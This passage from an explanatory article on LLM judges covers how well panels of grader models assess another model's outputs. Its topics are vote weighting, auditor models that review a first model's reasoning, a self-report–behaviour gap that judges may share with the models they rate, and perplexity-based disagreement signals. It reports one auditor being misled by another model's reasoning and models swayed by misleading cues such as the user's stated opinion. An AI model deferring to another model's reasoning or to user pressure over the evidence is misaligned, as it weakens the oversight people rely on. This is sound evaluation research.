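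Extra votes also don't increase the number of outputs tested, so five graders' verdicts on 150 outputs are still evidence about 150 outputs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

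Changing how the judges' votes are combined has brought only modest gains. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges whose failures overlapped with those of the generator or of the other judges. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a plain majority vote to 88.2%, but weighting judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%. In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing the voting rule on a small trusted set, but when they tried this on eight new datasets, a plain majority vote won every time.

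### Having one grader read another's reasoning

A second grader can also review the first one's reasoning before giving the final verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen a wrong option. Qwen2.5-72B answered first. An auditor from another model family then received the question, the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave its own answer.

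Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 resisted the majority cue well when it worked alone, answering 87.5% of questions correctly. When it audited Qwen, it scored only 40.0%, apparently because Qwen's reasoning misled it. That was lower than any of the nine models in the study scored alone under any of the four cues. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the cues, including the majority cue, where it scored 88.7%. But when the cue was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o scored 64.0%, slightly below Qwen without an auditor, while Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 89.0%.

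A developer therefore can't pick an auditor by how well it judges on its own. Wang, Lou and colleagues used labelled questions to choose an auditor for each cue, then tested the choices on other questions. This gave 88.4% across the four cues, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited every cue and 80.5% with no auditor. To use this method, a developer has to know which cue is present and repeat the selection for each new kind of work. The experiment provides less evidence on whether auditors should come from another model family, because its same-family pair had a small Qwen model answer first and so isn't directly comparable with the others. Given what happened to Kimi, a cautious developer would record the second grader's own verdict before showing it the first one's reasoning.

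### A bias that judges may share

Comparing model judges with each other cannot reveal a mistake they all make. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports signs of such a mistake. The 25 models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire, and then 151 people and three model judges rated samples of what the models wrote. No judge rated models from its own developer.

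The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The judges and the people agreed fairly well, at 0.59. So the judges seem to share with the models they rate some idea of a good assistant that human raters lack. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap between the 0.53 and 0.18 correlations.

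Contreras calls the result suggestive. It concerns one of five traits, rests on 25 models, and only just reaches significance (p = 0.04) without a correction for multiple tests. Noise in the ratings explains little of the gap, since correcting for it only raises the figure from 0.18 to 0.26. A developer who uses a panel for open-ended work should include some human judgements in the test set, because high agreement among the judges doesn't show whether they have such a bias.

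### Warning signals and retesting

Labeling every output is too expensive, so between tests a developer needs a signal that doesn't require labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model's perplexity on the generator's answer, which is high when the second model assigns the text low probability. The second model doesn't generate any text, so the check takes a single pass over the answer.

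On MMLU exam questions, a second model's perplexity identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. The advantage was greatest where the generator was confidently wrong. When OLMo 7B was the generator, its own uncertainty scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity scored 0.90. These two models are about the same size, and across the MMLU pairs, a larger gap in ability did not improve the signal.

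A second model's perplexity was not always a better signal than the first model's own. On a set of quiz questions, Llama 3 8B's perplexity on its own answers scored 0.89, while Qwen's perplexity on the same answers scored 0.77. All the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the answers worked better, but took ten to a hundred times as much compute, or more. With either method, two models that make the same mistake won't disagree, so low disagreement doesn't show that the outputs are right. Perplexity can also rise because a new generator writes in an unfamiliar style. Disagreement is a reasonable way to choose which outputs people should check first, and a sudden change in its average is a reason to retest.

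An update to either model is also a reason to retest. If the grader changes, the developer can rerun it on the stored, labeled outputs. Doing this at regular intervals would also catch unannounced changes to a hosted grader. If the generator changes, the stored outputs no longer represent its work, and the developer has to label new ones. Training the generator against the grader counts as such a change. Kuai and colleagues likewise warn that their measures of dependence describe particular versions of the models and need repeating.

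Retesting requires more labelled outputs as generators improve. If a new version of the other company's model is right 95% of the time instead of 70%, finding 150 wrong answers takes about 3,000 labelled outputs instead of 500.
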